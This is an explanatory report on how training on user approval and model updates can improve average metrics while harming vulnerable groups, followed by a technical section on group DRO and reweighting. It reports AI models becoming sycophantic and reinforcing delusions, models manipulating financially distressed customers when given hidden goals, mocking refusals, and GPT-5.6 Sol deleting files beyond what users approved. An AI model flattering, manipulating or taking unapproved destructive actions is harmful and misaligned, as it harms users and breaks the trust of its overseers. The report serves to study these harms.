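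Only about 0.1% of replies received a heart, so the 28% increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. A missing heart is weak evidence of what the reader thought. A group that rarely leaves hearts has little influence on the average. If one group's heart rate rises from 1% to 1.1% and an equally large group's falls from 0.02% to zero, the overall rate rises, even if everyone in the second group now finds the chatbot useless.

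Han and colleagues broke the results down by type of conversation and found the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Vulnerable people may be common in such conversations, but the study doesn't report which users gained or lost, and it doesn't show that the model singled anyone out. It does confirm that training on real reactions can produce behaviour that wins approval without helping people.

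Shapira and colleagues' theory helps to explain when approval makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Training raises the odds of agreement by the factor

(average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers) / (average of e^(βr) over correcting answers).

If agreeing answers always score 1 point higher and β is 2, training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 7.4. A model that agreed 20% of the time would then agree 65% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time would agree only 7% of the time. Training therefore does the most damage where the model was already unsure. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration.

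When training on user approval makes a model more agreeable, users who start with a false belief do worse. Suppose 90% of users have the right idea about some question, and a more agreeable model raises its accuracy for them from 94% to 99%. For the other 10%, accuracy falls from 80% to 40%. Average accuracy rises by half a point, and satisfaction may rise by much more. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known release in which sycophancy became a problem.

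### Do released models treat users differently?

Targeted harm requires a model to respond to signs of who the user is. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B for this by putting a short user biography before multiple-choice questions, 817 about common misconceptions and 1,000 about school science.

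On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers than when they were given no biography. Accuracy fell most for users in both groups. On the science questions, GPT-4's drops in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Claude refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% without a biography, and some of its refusals mocked the user's English. GPT-4 almost never refused to answer anyone.

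A user's country had a less consistent effect. Among highly educated users, Claude did significantly worse for Iranians, but GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no difference between users from the United States, Iran and China.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters who know little about a subject reward answers that confirm their mistakes, which teaches models to give worse answers to people who seem uneducated. They did not test this explanation, which would require giving the same biographies to a model before and after training on ratings. Language models wrote many of the biographies, and the researchers warn that these are caricatures and may exaggerate the effect. Few people introduce themselves this way, but chatbots that remember earlier conversations may have similar information about them.

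In a newer study, *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) looked at how people write instead of what they say about themselves. They had a language model translate Chinese users' real requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open models. Several aspects of fluency were each scored from 1 to 4, and a one-point improvement in one of them went with answers that were 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. A model ten times as large gave answers about 0.21 points better. If the effect is the same at every level, going from the worst to the best score on the aspect with the largest effect would improve answers by 0.42 points, as much as using a model 100 times as large.

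This doesn't necessarily mean that the models treated less fluent people worse. One of the aspects was how well the request developed its ideas, and a vaguer request gives any assistant less information. The effect of grammar was small, and it became negative when Zhou and colleagues compared requests with similar meanings. Another language model graded the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.55).

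The language of a question may matter less than it used to in technical subjects. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) found no detectable overall difference between Persian and English versions of engineering questions in four leading models from 2025. On up to a fifth of the questions, though, a model was right in one language and wrong in the other. Each model answered only once, so some of those differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

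The clearest recent evidence that models can exploit a user's vulnerability comes from a study of secret instructions, not of training on approval. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. They first found which of two options each model recommended on its own, then secretly told it to promote the other. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but when told to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

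Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or money trouble in this way. Among the nine open models, the instruction increased this exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said money was tight than for those who said it wasn't. For anxious customers, the difference was 6.7 points. Customers who said they knew little about the subject fared slightly better than those who said they knew a lot. GPT-6.1 Sol almost never promoted the hidden goal.

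These models already had the ability that targeting requires, so approval training would only have to reward its use. The resulting manipulation is hard to detect from outside. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to tell manipulative sales talk from ordinary sales talk, and the classifiers were right 79% of the time when given only the reply. Language models without this training averaged at most 62%, and guessing would score 50%. The trained classifiers also did worse on kinds of vulnerability that were missing from their training data.

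## Which released updates helped most users and harmed some?

Experiments with simulated users can show that training on approval can harm a small group, but not whether any real update has done so. A clear case would need evidence that an average measure improved, that an identifiable group did worse than before, and that the update caused the decline. None of the releases below clearly meets all three conditions. The closest is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

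### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers often test many small changes to post-training separately, then combine them in one model. The changes in this update involved fresher data, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

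Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose that the main reward scores a candid answer 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, and that two changes each add 0.2 points to the flattering answer's score. The candid answer still leads by 0.1 with one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.1 with both. If β is 20 in Shapira and colleagues' formula and the starting model flatters half the time, the trained model flatters in 12% of its answers with one change and 88% with both.

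OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users a new version while others kept the old one. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between pairs of answers, and how much people used the chatbot. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that one of several candidate versions, which employees called HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

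The results of OpenAI's standard tests of abilities and behaviour also generally looked good, but some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss it. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a sycophancy test, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

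The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had enough evidence of a problem to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was therefore in use for five days at most.

### Did flattery harm everyone or only a few?

The new version praised bad ideas. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the business had potential. OpenAI writes that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Users who wanted an honest opinion could have received a worse answer, and might not have noticed if they liked it.

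OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and shorter account, attributes the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. Users give a thumbs-up because they like an answer when they read it, before they can know whether acting on it will lose them money, for example on a café. If flattery made advice worse for most people, the update did not help a majority at a minority's expense, and most users may have lost something that their ratings didn't measure.

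It is hard to say how many people this applies to. The loudest complaints came from OpenAI users who may not be typical. The people in the A/B test were probably more typical, and they liked the update, but nobody has published a measure of whether the advice they received was good.

Serious harm seems to have been much less common. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a "very small percentage" of users in fragile mental states could have serious problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. An accountant in New York, for example, read in the chatbot's replies that he was living in a computer simulation.

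These two views are compatible. The same flattering answer might waste a little of one person's time and reinforce another person's delusion. But we can't tell from the case reports how much of the serious harm the April update caused, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't match the cases to versions of the model. HH was available for only a few days, while some people's troubles lasted for weeks or months. In March, before the update, Altman and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from users, and a California teenager who died in April began discussing suicide with ChatGPT.

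An earlier update, known internally as GG, may have done more harm than HH. GG dated from late March and was the version OpenAI restored, but Altman acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lacked its gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG may therefore be a better example than HH of an update that helped many users and harmed some, but the only evidence that it caused anyone's crisis is the same case reports.

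Case reports also lack a comparison group. If one user in a million had an unrelated crisis each week, 500 million weekly users would include 500 such people. But reporters can't find every case, so the true number of people harmed could be far higher than 50. To separate the update's effect from ordinary illness, someone would have to compare crisis rates among similar users of different versions. At the time, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

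### What OpenAI's later estimates measure

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it checked a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

These figures don't measure harm from the GPT-4o update. They come from a later period, when a less flattering model was the default, and OpenAI has no comparable figure from before April. They also count people who showed signs of a problem, whether or not the chatbot contributed to it.

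Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. Both sets of figures can be right, since that range estimates how many people might be vulnerable and the 0.07% is the share who showed signs of illness. If everyone in the 0.07% came from the vulnerable group, they would make up about 0.5% to 1.4% of it.

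Even at the lower figure, an A/B test can miss serious harm. Suppose 100,000 people use each version, and the new one doubles the share with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.14%. The number of such people rises from 70 to 140, which is far more than chance would explain. But the 70 additional people can change the share of users who return every day by at most 0.07 percentage points, so a developer who looks only at that share could miss the harm. With 10,000 people on each version, the number would rise from 7 to 14, which could easily be due to chance, so even counting the cases might not reveal the harm.

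Harm to some users could also make the result look better, because some of the people whose conversations went badly wrong came back every day and stayed for hours. A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long trial with 981 people, found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use caused the problems, but it does mean that a higher return rate is poor evidence that vulnerable users are doing well.

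Users whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations may also have been at greater risk. OpenAI found cases in which this memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that it did so broadly. Comparing users with and without memory could have tested this, but OpenAI's account gives no results for any separate group of users.

There is strong evidence that the average measures improved and that the update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. Vulnerable people plausibly did worse under HH than under GG, but no published measurement shows this.

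### A safer model that some people disliked

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 appears to have had the opposite effect. GPT-5 was less validating and more likely to challenge delusional ideas. Researchers from Common Sense Media and Stanford University compared the two, and Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist on the team, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the specific condition. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

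The Massachusetts Institute of Technology team also found significant improvement in simulated mental health crisis conversations, but GPT-5 still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. These studies suggest that vulnerable users got better answers, but they are not yet evidence that fewer of these users had a crisis.

Some users found GPT-5 colder and felt that they had lost a friend. Whether they were worse off depends on how the old model had affected them. Those who enjoyed its warm tone without depending on it lost something and may have gained nothing in return, but losing that warmth could have helped anyone the old model was drawing into a delusion. We can't tell from the complaints how many people were in each group.

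Commercial pressure favoured a warmer model. In October, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four people who had access to the message. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI had already promised to block a release over problems such as sycophancy even if A/B tests looked good, but its list of planned improvements did not mention separate results for different groups of users.

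### Problems that the overall figures missed

A group can also do worse because of the system around a model. In September 2025, users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex began to complain that it had become less capable around the time a new model, GPT-5-Codex, came out. The product's overall measures showed no immediate sign of a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes what engineers found in a week of looking for one.

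OpenAI built statistical models of how hourly user retention varied with the model, software version, operating system, time of day, type of hardware and other features of requests. It also ran the same tests on each type of hardware and stopped using some older machines that gave slightly worse results. All that the affected users had in common was that their requests had gone to those machines, and they had no way of knowing this.

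Codex also did worse in long sessions. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, Codex summarises it and continues from the summary. Tests confirmed that performance got worse the more often this happened within a session, and a growing share of sessions were being summarised. That shift alone can lower the average, even if results stay the same in each kind of session, just as changing a test's mix of questions can.

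The engineers also found a software bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer. In one example, an English explanation of code ended in Korean. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so even if it had caused all of them to fail, the overall success rate would have fallen by less than 0.25 percentage points.

This is good evidence that particular groups had worse results and that specific faults caused some of them, but it doesn't show that a new model helped most users at those groups' expense. Tibo reports no single large problem that explained the complaints, and gives no figures comparing success rates before and after the September release.

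### The heavy users of GPT-5.6 Sol

Most complaints about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, concerned how quickly it used up subscribers' allowances. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* reports that Altman had said GPT-5.6 was up to 54% more token-efficient than its predecessor as a coding agent. But some users who chose its highest reasoning setting used up their allowances much faster than they had with GPT-5.5.

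According to Xu and Wu, Thibault Sottiaux (also known as Tibo), who leads engineering for Codex, explained that the team had focused on average and median usage. If that account is right, this is a clear example of a minority hidden by a typical figure. But the remark does not appear in the Sottiaux posts quoted by The Decoder, by the blogger thezvi in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, or by Willison (2026). In those posts, he gives more specific causes.

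The Decoder reports that OpenAI had made the most expensive settings too easy to choose and had not shown clearly enough how they affected users' allowances. In a later post that thezvi quotes, Sottiaux said OpenAI had raised the amount of text Sol could work with at once from 272,000 to 372,000 tokens, which used up more of people's allowances than intended. At high reasoning settings, Sol also gave work to other copies of itself slightly more often than OpenAI had planned. These problems would mainly affect people with long or demanding tasks.

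One heavy user's records show how large the increase could be. Schmalbach, in *GPT-5.6 Sol Uses Twice the Tokens of GPT-5.5*, compared two periods of 14 days at the same reasoning setting:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,667 | 1,715 |
| Total tokens | 12.17 billion | 28.22 billion |
| Tokens per session | 7.30 million | 16.45 million |

Usage per session was 2.25 times as high with the new model. Schmalbach averaged about 120 sessions a day, so these figures are weak evidence about an ordinary subscriber. The tasks also differed between the two periods, and people may give a more capable model harder work.

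In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Confused about Codex limit usage after GPT-5.6 release (Plus plan)*, a user paying $20 a month reported that a fix of about 40 lines used around 15% of a five-hour allowance with Sol. But after the user switched back to GPT-5.5, tasks that had previously used 4% to 5% used 9% to 12%. If this user's estimates are right, something other than the choice of model had roughly doubled the usage, perhaps a change in the Codex software or in how OpenAI counted usage. The user also considered Sol's answers clearly better.

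The choice of average can change whether an update looks like an improvement. In a hypothetical group, 95 light users each use 1 unit of computing and 5 heavy users each use 10. An update cuts usage by 10% for the light users and multiplies it by 2.25 for the heavy users. The median user's usage falls by 10%, and the average of everyone's percentage changes is a fall of about 3%, but total usage rises by 37%, from 145 units to 198. A developer who looked only at the median would conclude that the model had become more efficient and miss the rise in total usage.

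OpenAI reset users' allowances twice in one day, returned to the lower text limit and, as Willison reports, temporarily removed the five-hour limit for its Plus, Business and Pro subscribers. eWeek's *OpenAI Temporarily Expands GPT-5.6 Sol Access for Paid Users* (2026) presents this removal as a response to strong demand, made possible by better efficiency. For a time, heavy users got less work from their subscriptions. The evidence doesn't show that their answers got worse, except that Sottiaux acknowledged that some existing tasks involving several AI agents no longer worked as well.

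More seriously, several users said that Sol had deleted their files without permission, and one of them lost almost everything on a computer. According to thezvi, OpenAI wrote in the model's documentation that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. In one case from that documentation, a user approved deleting three virtual machines, which are simulated computers. When Sol couldn't find them, it deleted three others.

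OpenAI found that this behaviour could be more pronounced when a developer's instructions emphasised persistence. The users at risk are those who let the model change files on its own, especially under such instructions. A rare event like this barely changes an average score for completed tasks, even though the harm from one deletion can outweigh the benefit of months of faster work. The reports don't establish how often it happened, and some of the users could have avoided the loss by keeping backups.

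### When the worst-served group gained most

Updates can also raise the average by helping the worst-served group most. In 2019, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* audit of commercial face classifiers. They found that the updates released after the first audit's public criticism had helped darker-skinned women, whom the classifiers had served worst, more than any other group.

The original results help explain why no trade-off was necessary. The programs made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, so there was little to gain there, and more than 60% of the errors were on darker-skinned women. Halving the error rate for that group alone would remove at least 30% of all errors.

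The same improvement would have raised overall accuracy much less on a test with fewer darker-skinned women. If the program that did worst on these women halved its error rate for them, its overall accuracy would rise by about 3.5 points on the audit's portraits, but by less than 0.8 points on the US government benchmark described earlier. A company that used only that benchmark would have had much less reason to make the improvement.

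## Can training protect the worst-off group, and what does that cost the rest?

The companies in the *Gender Shades* audit improved their results for the group they served worst after outsiders published the audit's findings. A developer can also train a model from the start to do better for that group. The best-known method is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks in their 2019 paper on Waterbirds.

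### Minimising the highest loss

Average-loss training looks for the model with the lowest value of

w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ,

where L is the mean loss on one group's training examples and w is the group's share of all examples. Group DRO looks for the model with the lowest value of

max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ),

which is the loss of the worst-off group. The shares no longer appear, so a group with 1% of the examples can matter as much as one with 99%.

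Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on a majority of 95% and 0.6 on a minority of 5%, while another has losses of 0.2 and 0.3 on the same groups. The first model is better under average-loss training, because its mean loss is 0.125 compared with 0.205. The second is better under group DRO, because its highest group loss is 0.3 compared with 0.6. Group DRO also offers some protection if the mix of users changes, since the mean loss for any mix of the groups can't exceed the worst group's loss.

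An earlier algorithm picked out the group with the highest loss at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Theirs gives each group a weight q and shifts the weights gradually. Each step has three parts:

1. Multiply each group's weight by e^(ηL), where η is a step size.
2. Divide the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Adjust the model to reduce q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + qₖLₖ.

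For example, two groups might start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 0.6. With a step size of 1, multiplying each weight by e raised to the group's loss gives 0.5 × e^0.1 = 0.553 and 0.5 × e^0.6 = 0.911. Dividing each by their total of 1.464 gives new weights of about 0.38 and 0.62. If the losses stayed the same, a second step would move the weights to 0.27 and 0.73. Once the losses are equal, both weights grow by the same factor, which the division cancels, so the weights stop changing. The procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

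### Why it first failed in large networks

With the usual training settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA, where the worst group scored 41.1% with either method. On the set of sentence pairs, it raised worst-group accuracy only from 65.7% to 66.4%.

The cause is memorisation, which also undid the benefit of weighting in the larger networks described earlier. When the training loss is close to zero in every group, group DRO has nothing left to improve. Waterbirds doesn't quite fit this explanation, because group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there from 60.0% to 76.9% even though the network had memorised all the training data.

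Sagawa and colleagues repeated the training with the two restraints described earlier, a strong penalty on large parameters and a much shorter run. A restrained network can't get every training example right, so the training method determines which ones it gets wrong. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the network correctly classified 35.7% of the worst group's training images after average-loss training and 97.5% after group DRO. On new images, the worst-group scores were 21.3% for average-loss training and 84.6% for group DRO. With the short run, the scores on new images were 6.7% and 86.0%.

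The model still did worse on new images than on training images, by 15.4 points for the smallest group in Waterbirds but only 1.0 point for the largest. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant. If C is 2, a group of 100 gets an extra 0.2 and a group of 10,000 an extra 0.02. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. Too high a value of C helped the small groups at the expense of the large ones.

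The table shows the results after the researchers tuned each method. "Fixed weights" means every group has the same total weight throughout training, whatever its loss.

| | Average-loss training | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA, average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA, worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
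| Sentence pairs, average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| Sentence pairs, worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Fixed weights worked fairly well on the pictures but lowered both scores on the sentence pairs. The smallest group isn't always the hardest to learn, and putting extra weight on an easy group leaves less for a hard one.

On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by almost 28 points and lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points. In 1,000 images with the same mix as the training data, that lower average means 65 errors instead of 30. Only about 12 of the 1,000 images show a waterbird on land. If that was the worst group, average-loss training got about 4 of the 12 wrong and group DRO about 1. Group DRO therefore makes about 3 fewer mistakes on these images and about 38 more on the rest.

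The effect on the average score depends on who will use the model. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports a later experiment in which average-loss training scored between 72.6% and 99.3% on the four Waterbirds groups, with a mean of 85.4%, while group DRO scored at least 91.4% on every group. If the four groups were equally common among users, group DRO would also have the better average.

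### When nobody has labelled the groups

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which is often expensive and sometimes impossible to get, but the labels don't have to be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of sex and added four irrelevant traits, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the right labels and 37.8% using average-loss training.

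*Just Train Twice* does not need group labels for the training data. It first trains a model briefly, so that the model learns the common patterns but does not memorise the exceptions. It then trains a second model on data in which the examples the first model got wrong appear many times. On Waterbirds, those errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19.1% of the errors but only 1.2% of the training data.

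On average across four data sets, the method closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between average-loss training and group DRO. It closed 95% of the gap on a set of online comments but only 48% on the sentence pairs, where the worst group made up 1.0% of the training data and 2.2% of the first model's errors.

Liu and colleagues still needed group labels for a small validation set, which they used to choose settings such as the length of the first run. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled images were enough to choose good settings, but with half as many, worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0%. So somebody still has to know which groups to protect, even if the labelling takes much less time.

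CVaR DRO minimises the mean loss on the fraction of training examples with the highest loss, so its objective needs no named groups. Li and colleagues used the same quantity to evaluate models. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, CVaR DRO raised worst-group accuracy much less than *Just Train Twice* did. They suggest this is because the highest-loss examples keep changing during training and often include many from other groups.

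*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) restricts which examples can receive extra weight during training. A second network, the adversary, assigns weights to the examples to make the main network's weighted loss as high as possible, while the main network learns to reduce it. The adversary is so simple that it can pick out only groups that share an obvious feature, such as the background of a picture.

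The paper compares these methods over five training runs each. The figures are average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 97.1% / 71.0% | 95.4% / 46.9% | 92.3% / 57.2% |
| CVaR DRO | 96.3% / 75.5% | 82.2% / 64.7% | 92.3% / 60.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 93.2% / 86.6% | 87.6% / 81.3% | 90.8% / 69.4% |
| Restricted adversary | 94.1% / 86.3% | 86.7% / 80.9% | 90.5% / 68.7% |
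| Group DRO | 93.2% / 91.1% | 92.3% / 88.4% | 88.5% / 70.0% |

On CelebA, using group labels to protect the worst group reduced the loss in average score. Group DRO lowered the average by 3.1 points, compared with 7.8 for *Just Train Twice*, and also helped the worst group more. On the online comments, group DRO lowered the average more. Liu and colleagues point out that group DRO can't handle the overlapping groups in those data and has to use coarser ones.

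These benchmarks all contain a known shortcut. On two data sets without one, the methods gave little or no benefit. On satellite images from later years than the training data, accuracy in the worst region was 32.4% with average-loss training, 30.4% with group DRO and at most 32.3% with the restricted adversary. Group DRO also lowered average accuracy from 53.3% to 51.9%.

### Groups with bad labels

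Methods that train a second model with extra weight on the first model's mistakes have trouble with mislabelled data. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training images come from a small group and the first model gets 10 of them wrong. If 50 other images are mislabelled and the first model gives the true answer for each, those count as mistakes too. Five sixths of the examples that receive extra weight then have false labels, which the second model has to memorise.

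Restricting the adversary is one answer, because random labelling errors have no simple feature in common that it could use to find them. When the researchers added such errors to Waterbirds and CelebA, the restricted adversary did much better than *Just Train Twice*. This wouldn't work for systematic errors. If annotators often mistake one dialect for rudeness, the dialect is a simple feature, so the adversary could find those examples and push the model to repeat the annotators' mistake.

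Group DRO can also go wrong when the group labels are right but the answers are unreliable. Suppose one group's data are so noisy that no model can get its loss below 0.6, while the other group could reach 0.1. With a step size of 1, the noisy group's weight rises from 50% to over 99% in ten steps. The other group's loss can then rise to 0.6 without changing the maximum, so that group loses accuracy without any benefit to the noisy group.

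One remedy is to penalise weights that move far from equality. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, analyse an objective of this kind:

λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + … + λₖLₖ − ν × D(λ, equal weights).

Here λ is the set of group weights that maximizes the expression, D measures how far those weights are from equal, and ν sets the strength of the penalty. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, each group's weight is proportional to e^(L/ν). If the noisy group's loss is 0.6, the other group's is 0.1, and ν = 0.5, the noisy group gets 73% of the weight however long training lasts.

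Cao and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can come within a constant factor of the lowest achievable worst-group loss, plus a small error, even if the labels contain arbitrary noise. The guarantee covers a single neuron, the smallest unit of a network, and assumes well-behaved data and known groups. They report promising results from using part of the algorithm in language-model pre-training, but the proof doesn't cover language models.

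A developer could also find the lowest loss that a model trained only for each group can reach, and subtract it from that group's loss. In the example, this would remove the noisy group's 0.6, and training would concentrate on whichever group still had room to improve. But the estimate of the lowest loss would be rough for a small group, and an estimate that was too high would hide a problem the developer could have fixed.

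### Retraining only the last layer

The early layers of an image network detect features, such as a beak or a shoreline, and the last layer combines them into an answer. A network trained on Waterbirds may detect the birds well enough but rely too much on the background. If so, a developer can keep the early layers and fit a new last layer on held-out data in which every group is the same size. According to *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023), this gives results similar to group DRO and needs group labels only for the held-out data.

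Some researchers then found that retraining the last layer helped, seemingly with no downside, even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected that the network pulls training examples of the same class together in a way it doesn't with held-out examples, but they saw little sign of this in a training run of normal length.

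They then varied the balance of the groups separately in the two stages while keeping the amount of data fixed. The minority groups ranged from 5% of the size of the majority groups to the same size. Retraining substantially improved worst-group accuracy only if the held-out data were more balanced than the original training data, and reduced it if they were less balanced. On the online comments, the retrained model did about as well as a whole network trained on data with the same balance.

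Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier, seemingly free gains in worst-group accuracy to unrecognized balancing. On Waterbirds, researchers had taken the held-out images from the validation set, which is much more balanced than the training set. On CelebA and the online comments, they had compared their results with a model that a poor balancing method had already damaged, so retraining had more room to help. When neither condition applied, retraining the last layer on the four standard data sets either lowered worst-group accuracy or made no clear difference.

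*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* also balances the groups indirectly. It multiplies the weight of each held-out example by e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the first model gave to the right answer. If γ is 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. The first model does worst on minority examples, so their share of the total weight increases.

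Last-layer retraining remains attractive because it takes little computing and generally kept average accuracy close to that of ordinary training. But how a developer balances the data matters. Cutting every group in Waterbirds to the size of the smallest would leave 224 of the 4,795 training images. Repeating or upweighting the rare examples keeps all the data, but when Hill and colleagues trained whole networks this way, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and the online comments collapsed partway through training. Equal groups aren't always best either, since worst-group accuracy on the sentence pairs fell as the groups approached equal size.

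### How reweighting can hurt a minority

Balancing can also harm the people it is meant to help. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied a common method that makes group and outcome statistically independent in the training data. It gives each person the weight

P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome).

In one of their simulations, a minority makes up 20% of patients. An illness affects 13.5% of the minority and 10% of the majority, or 10.7% of all patients. A sick person in the minority gets a weight of 10.7/13.5 = 0.79, while a healthy one gets 1.03, so the model underestimates how common the illness is in the minority.

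The share of sick minority patients missed by logistic regression, a simple statistical model, rose from 30.7% to 36.8% over 3,000 repetitions. That is 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 people in the minority group. Across six kinds of model, including a small neural network, the increase ranged from 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in every case.

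Accuracy hardly changed because the increase in missed illnesses was nearly offset by a drop in false alarms. For every 10,000 minority members, the model identified 154 fewer as sick. Of these, 82 really were sick and 72 were not, so the model made only 10 more errors overall, although a missed illness may do far more harm than a false alarm.

A fairness audit would have recorded an improvement, because reweighting narrowed the gap in missed cases between the two groups. Before reweighting, the model missed 10.3 percentage points fewer of the minority's cases than of the majority's, and afterwards the difference was 2.1 points. About 74% of the narrowing came from missing more of the minority's cases. When the group with more illness was instead the majority, missing more of its cases accounted for only 15% of the narrowing. This is because the weights pull every group towards the overall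 rate of illness, which is always closer to the larger group's rate.

The same method helped a minority with less recorded illness. When the illness affected 7% of the minority, reweighting lowered the share of missed cases in that group by 11.2 percentage points and raised it by 2.0 points in the majority. A developer therefore has to know which group has more recorded illness, and whether the difference is real, before using the method. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, which doctors screen for less often in some ethnic minorities. If the records undercount a group's cases, raising its predicted risk may correct an error.

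All the data were simulated with accurate labels, and the models were given each person's group. Real models often have to infer this from other information, and reweighting may then work differently. The result applies to one reweighting formula and doesn't show that group DRO has the same effect.

### Levelling down

Philosophers who write about equality discuss a problem called levelling down, in which a gap closes because the better-off lose and nobody gains. Most of the narrowing in Ionescu and colleagues' example happened this way. Critics of fairness methods raise the same problem with training that aims for equal scores.

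The simplest form of this objection is weak against group DRO, which doesn't aim for equality. Suppose the error rates are 20% for one group and 5% for another. Raising the second rate to 20% would meet a goal of equal error rates, but it wouldn't improve group DRO's objective, because the highest error rate would still be 20%. Liu and colleagues draw the same distinction between lowering the worst group's loss and making all the losses equal.

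But group DRO has no objection to the change either. It treats error rates of 20% and 5% as equal to 20% and 19%, because only the maximum counts. A developer can deal with this by choosing the model with the better average whenever two have about the same worst-group score, or by minimising a mixture of the two:

(1 − m) × average loss + m × worst-group loss.

With any m below 1, a needless loss for the better-off group makes the total worse.

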